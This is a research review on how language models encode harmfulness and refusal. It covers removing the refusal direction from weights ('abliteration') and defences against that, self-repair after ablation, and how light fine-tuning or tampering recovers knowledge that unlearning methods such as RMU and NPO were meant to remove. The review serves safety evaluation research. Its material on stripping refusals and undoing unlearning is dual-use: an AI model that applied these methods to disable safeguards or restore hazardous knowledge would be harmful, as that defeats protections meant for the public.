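Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so comparing the two kinds of request mixes up harmfulness with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated them by examining harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it.

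At the end of the request, the model's activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. After the formatting tokens, they resembled those for accepted harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. So within a few tokens, the activations shifted from mainly reflecting whether a request was harmful to mainly reflecting whether the model would refuse it. This held for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

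Zhao and colleagues then took a difference-in-means direction from each position and tested whether the two had different effects. They used harmless requests, such as one about how to "kill the lights" in a room, and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer is "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal. Adding the direction from the end of the request led the model to answer that the request could cause harm, while adding the direction from the later position left its answer at "No".

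The first result is strong evidence for a separate representation of harm, because ordinary pressure to refuse would have favoured "No". The second is more ambiguous, because a "No" could mean either that the model's assessment of harm hadn't changed or that the direction favours words of refusal.

Other evidence suggests that models usually still recognise harm when they no longer refuse. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on their internal representation of harm. They turned that representation into a detector of unsafe requests, which matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained for the purpose. These results fit the earlier finding that removing OLMo-3's refusal direction hardly changed its moral judgements.

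Refusing a harmful request seems to involve at least two stages, recognising harm and then declining. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness directions varied between types of risk, while the refusal directions were more alike. This would explain why removing one direction can stop refusals on many subjects, since different kinds of recognition all lead to a similar decision.

### Whether training makes refusal easy to remove

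Chat models often refuse in a few stock phrases. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is why one direction can control refusal. If a model learns to give almost the same short reply to every harmful request, one signal is enough to trigger it. "Abliteration" is an informal name for removing the refusal direction from the model's weights.

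To test the idea, they fine-tuned three chat models on longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each reply gave a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal, and then the ethical reasons for it. The training set also contained 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers. They then removed from each model the direction whose removal reduced refusals most without making the model incoherent. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused before and after removal.

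| Model | Original model | After training on longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100 → 20.7 | 100 → 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100 → 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100 → 96.7 |

Removal also did more damage to the retrained models. The retrained Llama lost almost five points on a test of general knowledge, while the original lost less than one, and about a tenth of the retrained model's replies became incoherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal in the retrained models is spread over more dimensions and is more entangled with their other abilities.

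This shows that further training can change how much refusal depends on one direction. It doesn't show that the length or reasoning of the refusals caused the change, because the comparison was with the original models rather than with models given the same amount of extra training on short refusals. Timing could also explain the result. The longer replies begin with a neutral overview, so the processing that leads to refusal may happen only after the model starts writing, but the researchers took their directions from before the reply. They also counted a reply as a refusal if a judge model classified it as safe, so a harmless overview that never reached the refusal could have counted as one.

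A failed removal may also just mean that researchers couldn't extract the right direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edited the weights of two models to disguise the refusal signal while trying to keep their behaviour the same. After removal, the disguised models scored only 2.16 points (Llama 3 8B) and 14.70 points (Gemma 2 9B) higher on refusal than the undisguised ones. These small gains suggest that disguise alone doesn't easily produce the resistance that Abu Shairah and colleagues saw, though a better disguise might.

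Some models have a refusal direction before chat training, so the brief refusals in that training are probably not its whole cause. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusal direction controlled refusal both before and after chat training, and a vector taken from the chat model could induce or prevent refusals in the base model. For these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

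Where that mechanism came from is less clear. Recent pretraining data may include conversations in which chatbots refuse requests, so a base model could have learned to refuse from them. To address this, Kissane and colleagues also studied LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, and it did not fit the pattern of chat training reinforcing an existing mechanism. In the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane agreed that the pretraining of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 was less transparent, and added that Pythia 12B, trained on an older collection of text, refused 13% of harmful requests. Some refusal evidently doesn't depend on imitating ChatGPT, though strong, concentrated refusal may well depend on it; two older models are not enough to establish this.

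### In what sense refusal is single

The decision to refuse is closer to a single mechanism than the processing that leads to it. In many 2024 chat models, refusals of openly harmful requests depend on a signal present just before the reply, and removing one direction erases enough of that signal to stop most of these refusals. The direction is therefore close to a bottleneck for those requests, but not for refusal in general, because models can still refuse incomplete or impossible requests without it.

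There is good evidence for several refusal directions but only weak evidence that they are redundant, because removing one of the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found was enough to stop some refusals. Results from the larger Qwen3 models fit redundancy better, since removing one direction does little and removing several does more. But a single strong signal could produce the same result if the first extraction captured only part of it.

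## How a network compensates when a part is removed

Researchers have looked for redundancy by switching off single components, such as an attention head or a whole layer, and watching how the others respond. The others often partly make up for the loss. This self-repair can make the removed component look much less important than it is.

Suppose two attention heads write along the same direction. Head A normally writes 2, and head B, in a later layer, writes 1. Removing A raises B's contribution to 2.5.

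| Intervention | A writes | B writes | Total left along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cut A | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cut B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cut both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Project the direction out everywhere | erased | erased | 0 |

Cutting A lowers the total by only 0.5, although A normally supplies two-thirds of it. Cutting B lowers it by 1, so ranking the heads by the damage from removing each one would put B first. These separate losses add up to 1.5, but cutting both heads together lowers the total by 3.

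Directional ablation (last row) leaves 0 no matter how strongly B responds, so it can't reveal the compensation. Component ablation can reveal it if it removes the right components together.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

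Three heads in the late layers, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. To remove a head, the team replaced its output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name to copy but keeps any constant signal that later layers may rely on. With the name movers removed, other heads that don't normally copy the name began to do so. The team called these backup name movers.

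*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups matter. On its prompts, removing the three name movers changed the model's margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, much as in the two-head example.

A dormant backup is hard to find because, in the intact model, it can look exactly like a head with no role in the task. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can fail to tell the two apart. They therefore ablate each candidate head $u$ twice, once with the primary heads $S$ present and once with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows:

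$$\text{score}(u)=\text{effect of removing }u\text{ without }S\;-\;\text{effect of removing }u\text{ with }S.$$

In the two-head example, removing B does 1 unit of damage when A is present and 2.5 when A is gone, so B scores the difference, 1.5. On GPT-2 small, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the team instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. So the backups respond to the loss of the name movers specifically, not to damage in general. When the team removed the name movers but held the heads they had found at their normal outputs, the margin fell sharply, which shows that these heads were compensating for the loss.

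The method needs the primary components as a starting point, which seriously limits its use in searching for unknown mechanisms. The ranking also contains false alarms. Its average precision was 0.557, where 1 would mean that all eight backups came first among the 141 candidates.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar backup behaviour beyond GPT-2 and name copying. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated whole attention layers by substituting outputs from other prompts, then compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and everything after it can adjust.

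The total effect ought to be at least as large as the direct effect, because losing a layer could also disrupt later computation. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. In one example, after the team ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. In the middle layers, compensation of all kinds restored about 70% of the lost logit. For layer 23, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation, which measures how regular the response was rather than how much it restored.

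It isn't obvious why training would produce protection against damage that never occurs in use. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause, since this training technique randomly switches off parts of the network and so might favor networks with backup parts. McGrath and colleagues found this compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

### Repair without a spare part

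Some of the compensation doesn't come from backups at all. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Many late-layer heads showed self-repair, but on average it made up for only part of the head's contribution. The amount varied widely, even for the same head. It could be negligible on one token and larger than the head's contribution on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

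One cause is normalisation. Before a model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, so what remains is divided by a smaller number and comes out larger. Suppose the stream is $(8,6)$, normalisation divides it by its length, and the correct token's logit is the first coordinate of the result. The length is 10, so the logit is 0.8, and a head that contributed $(5,2)$ has a direct effect of $5/10=0.5$. Removing that head leaves $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so the logit is $3/5=0.6$. With the old scale it would have been $3/10=0.3$. The logit therefore falls by only 0.2, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a sign that the mechanism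 matters rather than as a precise figure.

Another cause is anti-erasure. An early component may add $x$ to a logit while a later one, responding to it, subtracts $0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. If someone removes the early component, the later one stops subtracting, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. This counts as $0.7x$ of self-repair even though nothing has taken over the early component's job. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The team tracked individual neurons in a smaller model and found that the ones compensating differed from prompt to prompt.

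Layers partly cancel one another even in an intact network. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This pattern appeared during pretraining, and each layer's correction grew or shrank with the contribution of the layer before it. Removing a layer's contribution should therefore also reduce the next layer's correction, which would look like repair. But this can't explain every case, because GPT-2, the model in which Wang and colleagues found backup heads, was one of the two families without the pattern.

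Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair in general is this kind of release. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the verdict. Then, instead of simply deleting that signal, they varied it. They set each neuron to values between its activation on a statement and its activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Let $\lambda$ be 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. In this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the right verdict roughly followed a straight line:

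$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

With $\text{own}_r=1$ and $\gamma_r=-3$, for example, the component works against the verdict by 2 in the normal model, supports it by 1 at the halfway point, and supports it by 4 when the signal is fully reversed. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at intermediate values with a median error of 9% of each component's range. On the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect fitted the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

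In an ordinary ablation, the data determine the value of $\lambda$. Part of the apparent self-repair may therefore be an artefact of how far the ablation pushes the signal, and this could also explain some of the unevenness that Rushing and Nanda saw.

However, a straight line doesn't rule out backups. With $\text{own}_r=1$ and $\gamma_r=-1$, a component contributes nothing in the normal model and 1 when the signal is gone. It counts as a counterweight by the definition, but it behaves like a dormant backup that comes on gradually. The experiments therefore support the claim that compensation is proportional to the loss more strongly than the claim that there are no backups. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two figures come from different interventions and tasks, so they don't contradict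 each other.

Whether compensation is evidence of redundancy depends on the mechanism. A backup head is a second way of doing the same thing, but normalisation and anti-erasure can preserve an answer even when the network has only one way of producing it.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these contributions on the name-copying task. When they removed the ten most important name-retrieving heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 of the lost logits. Other components, including any true backups, supplied 0.51 of this. Another 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the right name but did so less after the removal. Normalisation accounted for most of the remainder.

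Compensation varied with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data, after removing enough heads to take away 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model recovered the full loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model remained 0.38 logits worse off. One reason is that the larger model suppressed the right name less to begin with, so there was less suppression to release. The responses of its other heads also restored less. This is a single task, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, but the result does not support the idea that larger networks automatically compensate better.

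### Silent features behind refusal

Self-repair could help explain why refusal sometimes survives when researchers remove only some of its parts. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, tested this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sparse autoencoders to break activations into features. For each of 861 harmful requests, they looked for features whose ablation turned a refusal into a harmful answer. Across all requests, they found 110 critical features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma.

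Many of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, weren't active on the requests for which they were supposedly critical. Yet leaving the inactive features out of the ablation made it succeed on far fewer requests, down from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues conclude that ablating the active features lets the inactive ones become active and compensate, which they call the "only plausible explanation".

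The claim that the features switched on is largely sound. Ablating a feature subtracts its contribution, so ablating one that stays at zero changes nothing. If ablating the inactive features as well changed the outcome, they must have been active at some point during the ablated run. But this could have happened without compensation, because a feature may be inactive while a model reads a request and active while it writes the reply.

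To check, the team ablated only the active features and recorded what the inactive ones did. In Llama, 74% of the inactive features came on at system tokens, which are formatting tokens rather than part of the user's request. About 97% of those came on at the marker that opens the text. This is hard to reconcile with the compensation account, because a token in these models can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. Features that come on at the opening marker therefore can't be responding to the harmful request that follows, or to the model being about to accept it. More probably, the ablation disturbed the marker's activations and these features came on as a side effect.

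The disturbance could still affect the reply, because later tokens can read from the marker, but it might garble the reply rather than restore refusal. Prakash and colleagues counted an ablation as successful only if a classifier judged the reply harmful, so a garbled reply would also have counted as a failure. Ablating the silent features may only have prevented some of this damage. The drop in successes doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

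The evidence from Gemma is better. The silent features became active at a wide range of tokens, and the opening marker accounted for only 16% of the activity. When the team forced these features to high values during harmless requests, Gemma's output described meditation as potentially harmful, and still higher values made the model refuse to discuss it. Llama produced only broken text containing the word "no". Ablating the same number of random features had almost no effect in either model, but those features were all active, so this comparison doesn't test what silent features do.

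The single-direction result can hold even if the silent features are true backups, because several features can contribute to refusal through the same direction. Prakash and colleagues chose their initial candidates by how closely each feature's output aligned with the refusal direction. A backup that becomes active would therefore write at least partly along that direction, like head B in the opening example, and directional ablation would erase that part of its output.

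### A handle that isn't a bottleneck

In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) test whether causal handles are also bottlenecks. They began with features that were causal handles because clamping them (holding them at fixed values) had suppressed a behaviour. They then used optimisation to search for a small change elsewhere in the activations that would restore the behaviour while the clamp stayed on. They count the features as a complete bottleneck only if no permitted change can do this.

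In most valid cases, such a change existed. The recovery rate ranged from about 75% to 100%. It was lowest when the test was whether a simple classifier could again detect a suppressed concept in the activations, and highest on the name-copying task. In a test on biology questions, 90 of 91 suppressed answers returned. In the refusal test, the clamp made the model refuse requests it had previously answered, and the optimised change stopped the refusal in 23 of 24 cases. Only 15 of those 24 replies were close to the original ones, so stopping the refusal didn't always restore the earlier behaviour.

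These results show that a route exists, but they don't show that the model would ever use it. Optimisation can find combinations of activations that no ordinary input produces. Wang and Veitch's work on truthfulness, described earlier, is a particular reason for caution because their optimised edits often worked just as well on randomly chosen heads. If a trained change can produce a behaviour from almost anywhere in the network, almost nothing is a bottleneck by Cui and colleagues' definition.

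Another weakness of the biology test is that the optimisation was aimed at the correct answer, so it may have supplied the answer rather than recovered knowledge from the model. A stronger test would tune the change on some questions and check whether it also brought back the answers to others, as relearning experiments do.

Llama 2 still refused some requests after directional ablation, and an ordinary written instruction was enough to produce those refusals. They are therefore better evidence of an alternative route that a model uses in practice than Cui and colleagues' test is. That test is more useful as a warning that anyone claiming a bottleneck has to look for other routes.

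### Self-repair and relearning

Self-repair and the return of unlearned knowledge are different processes, though in both a network regains something that researchers tried to remove. Self-repair happens within one forward pass. The remaining components keep the same weights and produce different outputs only because their inputs have changed, so the compensation stops when the researcher stops ablating the missing part. Relearning changes the weights themselves, and the result persists after training ends.

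Self-repair also can't be what brings unlearned knowledge back. If an automatic backup could supply the answers, it would have kept doing so, and the unlearning would have appeared to fail from the start. When a model no longer answers, any automatic compensation wasn't enough. Unlearning by training suppresses backups more than a single ablation does, because the training error is computed from the model's final output. If head B takes over from head A, the answer still affects the error on the forget set, and training continues to suppress it.

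Relearning doesn't require a backup either. In the example of the two heads that write a total of 3, unlearning could leave both heads alone but add a later component that writes −3. The total would then be 0, and the model couldn't answer. If fine-tuning weakened the new component, the signal from the same two heads would come through again. The network would have recovered the knowledge without a second copy or a spare route, and we couldn't have predicted this by ablating A or B in the original model.

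## How light fine-tuning brings back unlearned knowledge

Unlearning could easily produce a component that cancels a signal, like the one that wrote −3 in the last example. The usual methods train a model until it stops giving certain answers, or until its activations become disordered on text about a certain subject. Their training objectives don't measure whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

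### What the unlearning methods train

Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to the texts it trains on. Gradient ascent does the reverse for the forget set. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed simply putting a minus sign in front of the usual objective. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, gradient ascent minimises

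$$\mathcal L_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The logarithm has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing this loss long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent alone soon wrecks the whole model, which starts to write gibberish. Researchers therefore often combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, a method Deeb and Roger tested under the name gradient difference.

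Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse replies. NPO treats each forget text as a worse reply and leaves out the better one. It also keeps a frozen copy of the original model, whose probabilities are $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

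Let $r$ be the ratio of the model's current probability for a text to its original probability. Each example pushes the weights in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but NPO multiplies the push by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start, $r=1$ and this factor is 1, so the two methods agree. With $\beta=1$, once a text's probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value, the factor is about 0.02 and the text has almost no further effect. This makes the model collapse more slowly than under gradient ascent. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. But NPO's push weakens once a text becomes improbable, whether the information is gone or something is blocking it.

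Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activation at a chosen layer for token $t$, and $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ the original model's activation there. The loss, as *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives it, is in essence

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2.$$

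Here $u$ is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), RMU draws the coordinates of $u$ at random between 0 and 1. The first term pulls activations on forget texts towards the meaningless target vector, and the second keeps activations on other texts where they were.

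Suppose activations have two coordinates and the target $c\,u$ is $(3.6,\,4.8)$. A forget-set token at $(2,1)$ adds $1.6^2+3.8^2=17$ to the loss, which training can remove by moving the activation to the target. A retain-set token that drifts from $(1,2)$ to $(1,2.5)$ adds $0.25\alpha$. The lowest-loss solution is a kind of switch that detects the forbidden subject, sends the activations to the target, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. RMU models behave roughly like this. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes them as highly sensitive to keywords, with distorted activations for every token after the one that triggers the switch.

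*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that pushing activations to a random target, as RMU does, lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical replies. RMU trains only a few of the lower layers, so whatever the other layers store is unchanged.

### The WMDP benchmark

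Much of the evidence on unlearning uses one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had specialists write several thousand four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions are a proxy because they cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it, and the team removed anything its experts judged sensitive. Researchers take the letter (A, B, C or D) with the highest logit as the model's answer, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%.

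Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, related to RMU, that pushes activations towards a vector representing a novice's ignorance of the subject. It reduced the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The unlearning was less precise than it appears from these averages, because the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology.

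Li and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned model's activations. The classifiers did little better than chance, and the team concluded that their method didn't "merely mask or hide the information superficially". But these classifiers can only find information that reaches the activations. As Deeb and Roger point out, information can remain in the weights without showing up in the activations, and classifiers also fail on RMU models that still produce the answers when given a cleverly worded prompt.

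### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger tested what knowledge is left in a model's weights after unlearning. They divided each forget set into five independent groups of 157 questions, made a model unlearn all five, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. They unlearned from plain text and retrained with multiple-choice questions, so the retraining didn't simply reverse the unlearning using the same data.

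Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. For knowledge from pretraining, the forget sets were twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects with little in common, and a version of WMDP from which Deeb and Roger had removed questions that depended on the same information. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. In the main comparison, Deeb and Roger used only unlearning runs that lost no more than 5% of the original accuracy on the retain set.

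A more informative measure than their ratio of at least 88% is the share of the gap recovered:

$$\text{share of the gap}=\frac{\text{accuracy after recovery}-\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after unlearning}}.$$

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a result from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. A model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology before unlearning with RMU and 29.9% after it. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised the score to 62.4%, which recovered $(62.4-29.9)/(64.4-29.9)$, or 94%, of the drop.

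The ratio of recovered accuracy to original accuracy can be high even when fine-tuning has restored little of what unlearning removed. If a model originally scores 80% and recovers to 70.4%, the ratio is 88%. That model has regained 81% of its lost accuracy if unlearning had lowered its score to 30%, but only 52% if unlearning had lowered it to 60%. In Deeb and Roger's results, training on wrong answers lowered accuracy less than the other two methods did, so its high ratio is weaker evidence of recovery.

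Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy substantially, but retraining restored it nearly to its original level. Deeb and Roger also checked whether the retain term had limited the unlearning. They made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but accuracy on the facts from the forget set was still high after retraining. Even with no retain term, retraining often recovered the facts.

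To check whether their test could detect well-hidden knowledge, the researchers hid some in a model themselves. They first trained only the first half of the model's layers on invented people's birthdays, until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some of the birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, although the first half still contained everything the model had learned about them. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays raised accuracy on the other hidden ones to 83%. So the test works at least when the hiding is selective and takes place in later layers.

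### Knowledge from fine-tuning

A model can only have learned invented birthdays in fine-tuning, so they also allow a comparison between kinds of knowledge. When Deeb and Roger unlearned the birthdays without freezing any layers, RMU again failed to remove them. But after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery ratio was below 35%. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, these models must have answered fewer than 35% of the questions correctly. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so there is little sign that much knowledge was left to recover.

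Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that further training can easily reverse. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, and such facts aren't always easy to remove. In the experiment with frozen layers, unlearning couldn't change the layers that held the birthdays, and most of the knowledge came back. Still, the many evaluations that teach a model invented facts and then have it unlearn them may make an unlearning method look better than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

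### Relearning from related public text

Retraining can bring knowledge back even when the new text contains neither that knowledge nor a sample of similar facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the Harry Potter novels and related discussions, then made it unlearn them by training on altered versions of the text. They then retrained it on passages with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning and "Hermione Granger" after retraining. Retraining recovered the missing name in over 70% of tests when the unlearning had been light, and less often when it had been longer.

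In another experiment, Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent, NPO and other methods to stop a model from reciting an excerpt of the fifth Harry Potter novel. They then trained it on general facts about the main characters, written by a GPT model and containing none of the excerpt. The model's continuations became much closer to the original wording again. The sample was only 15 passages, but general facts about the characters could hardly have taught the model the excerpt's exact words.

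This is hard to reconcile with Deeb and Roger's finding that gradient difference removed fine-tuned birthdays, since the model had also memorised the excerpt in fine-tuning. One likely reason is a difference in the amount of unlearning, which clearly affected the results in Hu and colleagues' own tests. The facts also differ in how connected they are, since the names and events in a novel repeatedly occur together, while randomly chosen birthdays are unrelated to each other.

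Hu and colleagues used lists of common first names to test how the strength of an association affects whether retraining on one half restores the other. They trained a model on lists in which "Anthony" was followed by "Mark" a set number of times, made it unlearn the pair, and retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps of retraining, the model produced the pair in all the tests if the pair had originally appeared seven times per list, in 23% if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once.

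For WMDP, Hu and colleagues wrote short texts of general knowledge based on public articles and checked that these didn't directly answer any test question. They removed the answer options from 70 questions, had the models answer in their own words, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B originally averaged 5.92. After NPO, applied through fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, it averaged 1, and after relearning it averaged 5.08. Gradient ascent and gradient difference gave similar results, with 83% to 85% of the lost score returning. They found that unlearning was particularly easy to reverse when it trained only added weights, but unlearning that changed all the weights failed too.

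These scores don't directly measure how many facts the model knows. The judge rated how relevant an answer was, so an unlearned model that had been writing garbled text could gain many points by writing fluently about the right subject again.

### How few steps it takes

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how quickly fine-tuning could reverse eight unlearning methods in Llama 3 8B. They limited the fine-tuning to 16 steps and 128 examples, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Every method that had left the model working well lost more than 30 points of its effect on the WMDP biology benchmark. For six of the eight methods, one step on 64 examples raised the score by over 25 points.

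The table shows four of the methods. The original model scored 70% on WMDP biology and 0.78 on a test of conversation. The "after tampering" column gives the highest score from six kinds of intervention on weights or activations. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective of the six. Representation rerouting is another method that redirects activations, and TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) trains a model to withstand later fine-tuning.

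| Method | After unlearning | After tampering | Share of the gap | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 93% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 70% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 19% | 0.12 |

TAR was the only method that mostly resisted fine-tuning, but Che and colleagues consider this unremarkable because the model it produced could barely hold a conversation.

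Their design is less strict than Deeb and Roger's, because some of the fine-tuning used biology papers from the forget set, which might have taught the model the answers again. But that can't easily explain the results after a single step. The biology part of WMDP has nearly 1,300 questions, so a gain of 25 points means more than 300 additional right answers, and it isn't plausible that the model learned so many separate facts from one update on 64 passages. It could have learned to answer with a letter again, or to stop distorting its activations, and in either case the facts would already have been in its weights.

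### Whether the tests teach the answers

Feng and colleagues object that relearning tests can give a model new information that researchers then mistake for old knowledge. They tested this on TOFU, a widely used benchmark about 200 invented authors. They took Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed and so with no knowledge of these authors, and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose considerably. Some questions evidently contain patterns that help a model answer the others, so a gain of this kind on TOFU doesn't show that a model had retained anything.

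They raise a similar worry that a prompt optimised by an algorithm to draw out unlearned answers could itself supply those answers. A prompt of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers to 55% of the WMDP biology questions. To test this, they optimised a prompt on a copy of a small Llama model, after the copy had memorised the test. The prompt then raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. It may have leaked answers, but it could also have made the model better at taking this kind of test.

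Fine-tuning can carry far more information than a prompt, but the answers still have to come from the training data or the model. In Deeb and Roger's test, the training data didn't contain them, and a model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2%. TOFU fails this check, which Deeb and Roger could run only on invented facts, since no comparable model lacks the history and science in their other sets. For those sets, the retrained original model is a partial substitute, because if retraining mainly taught test-taking, the original should have gained from it too.

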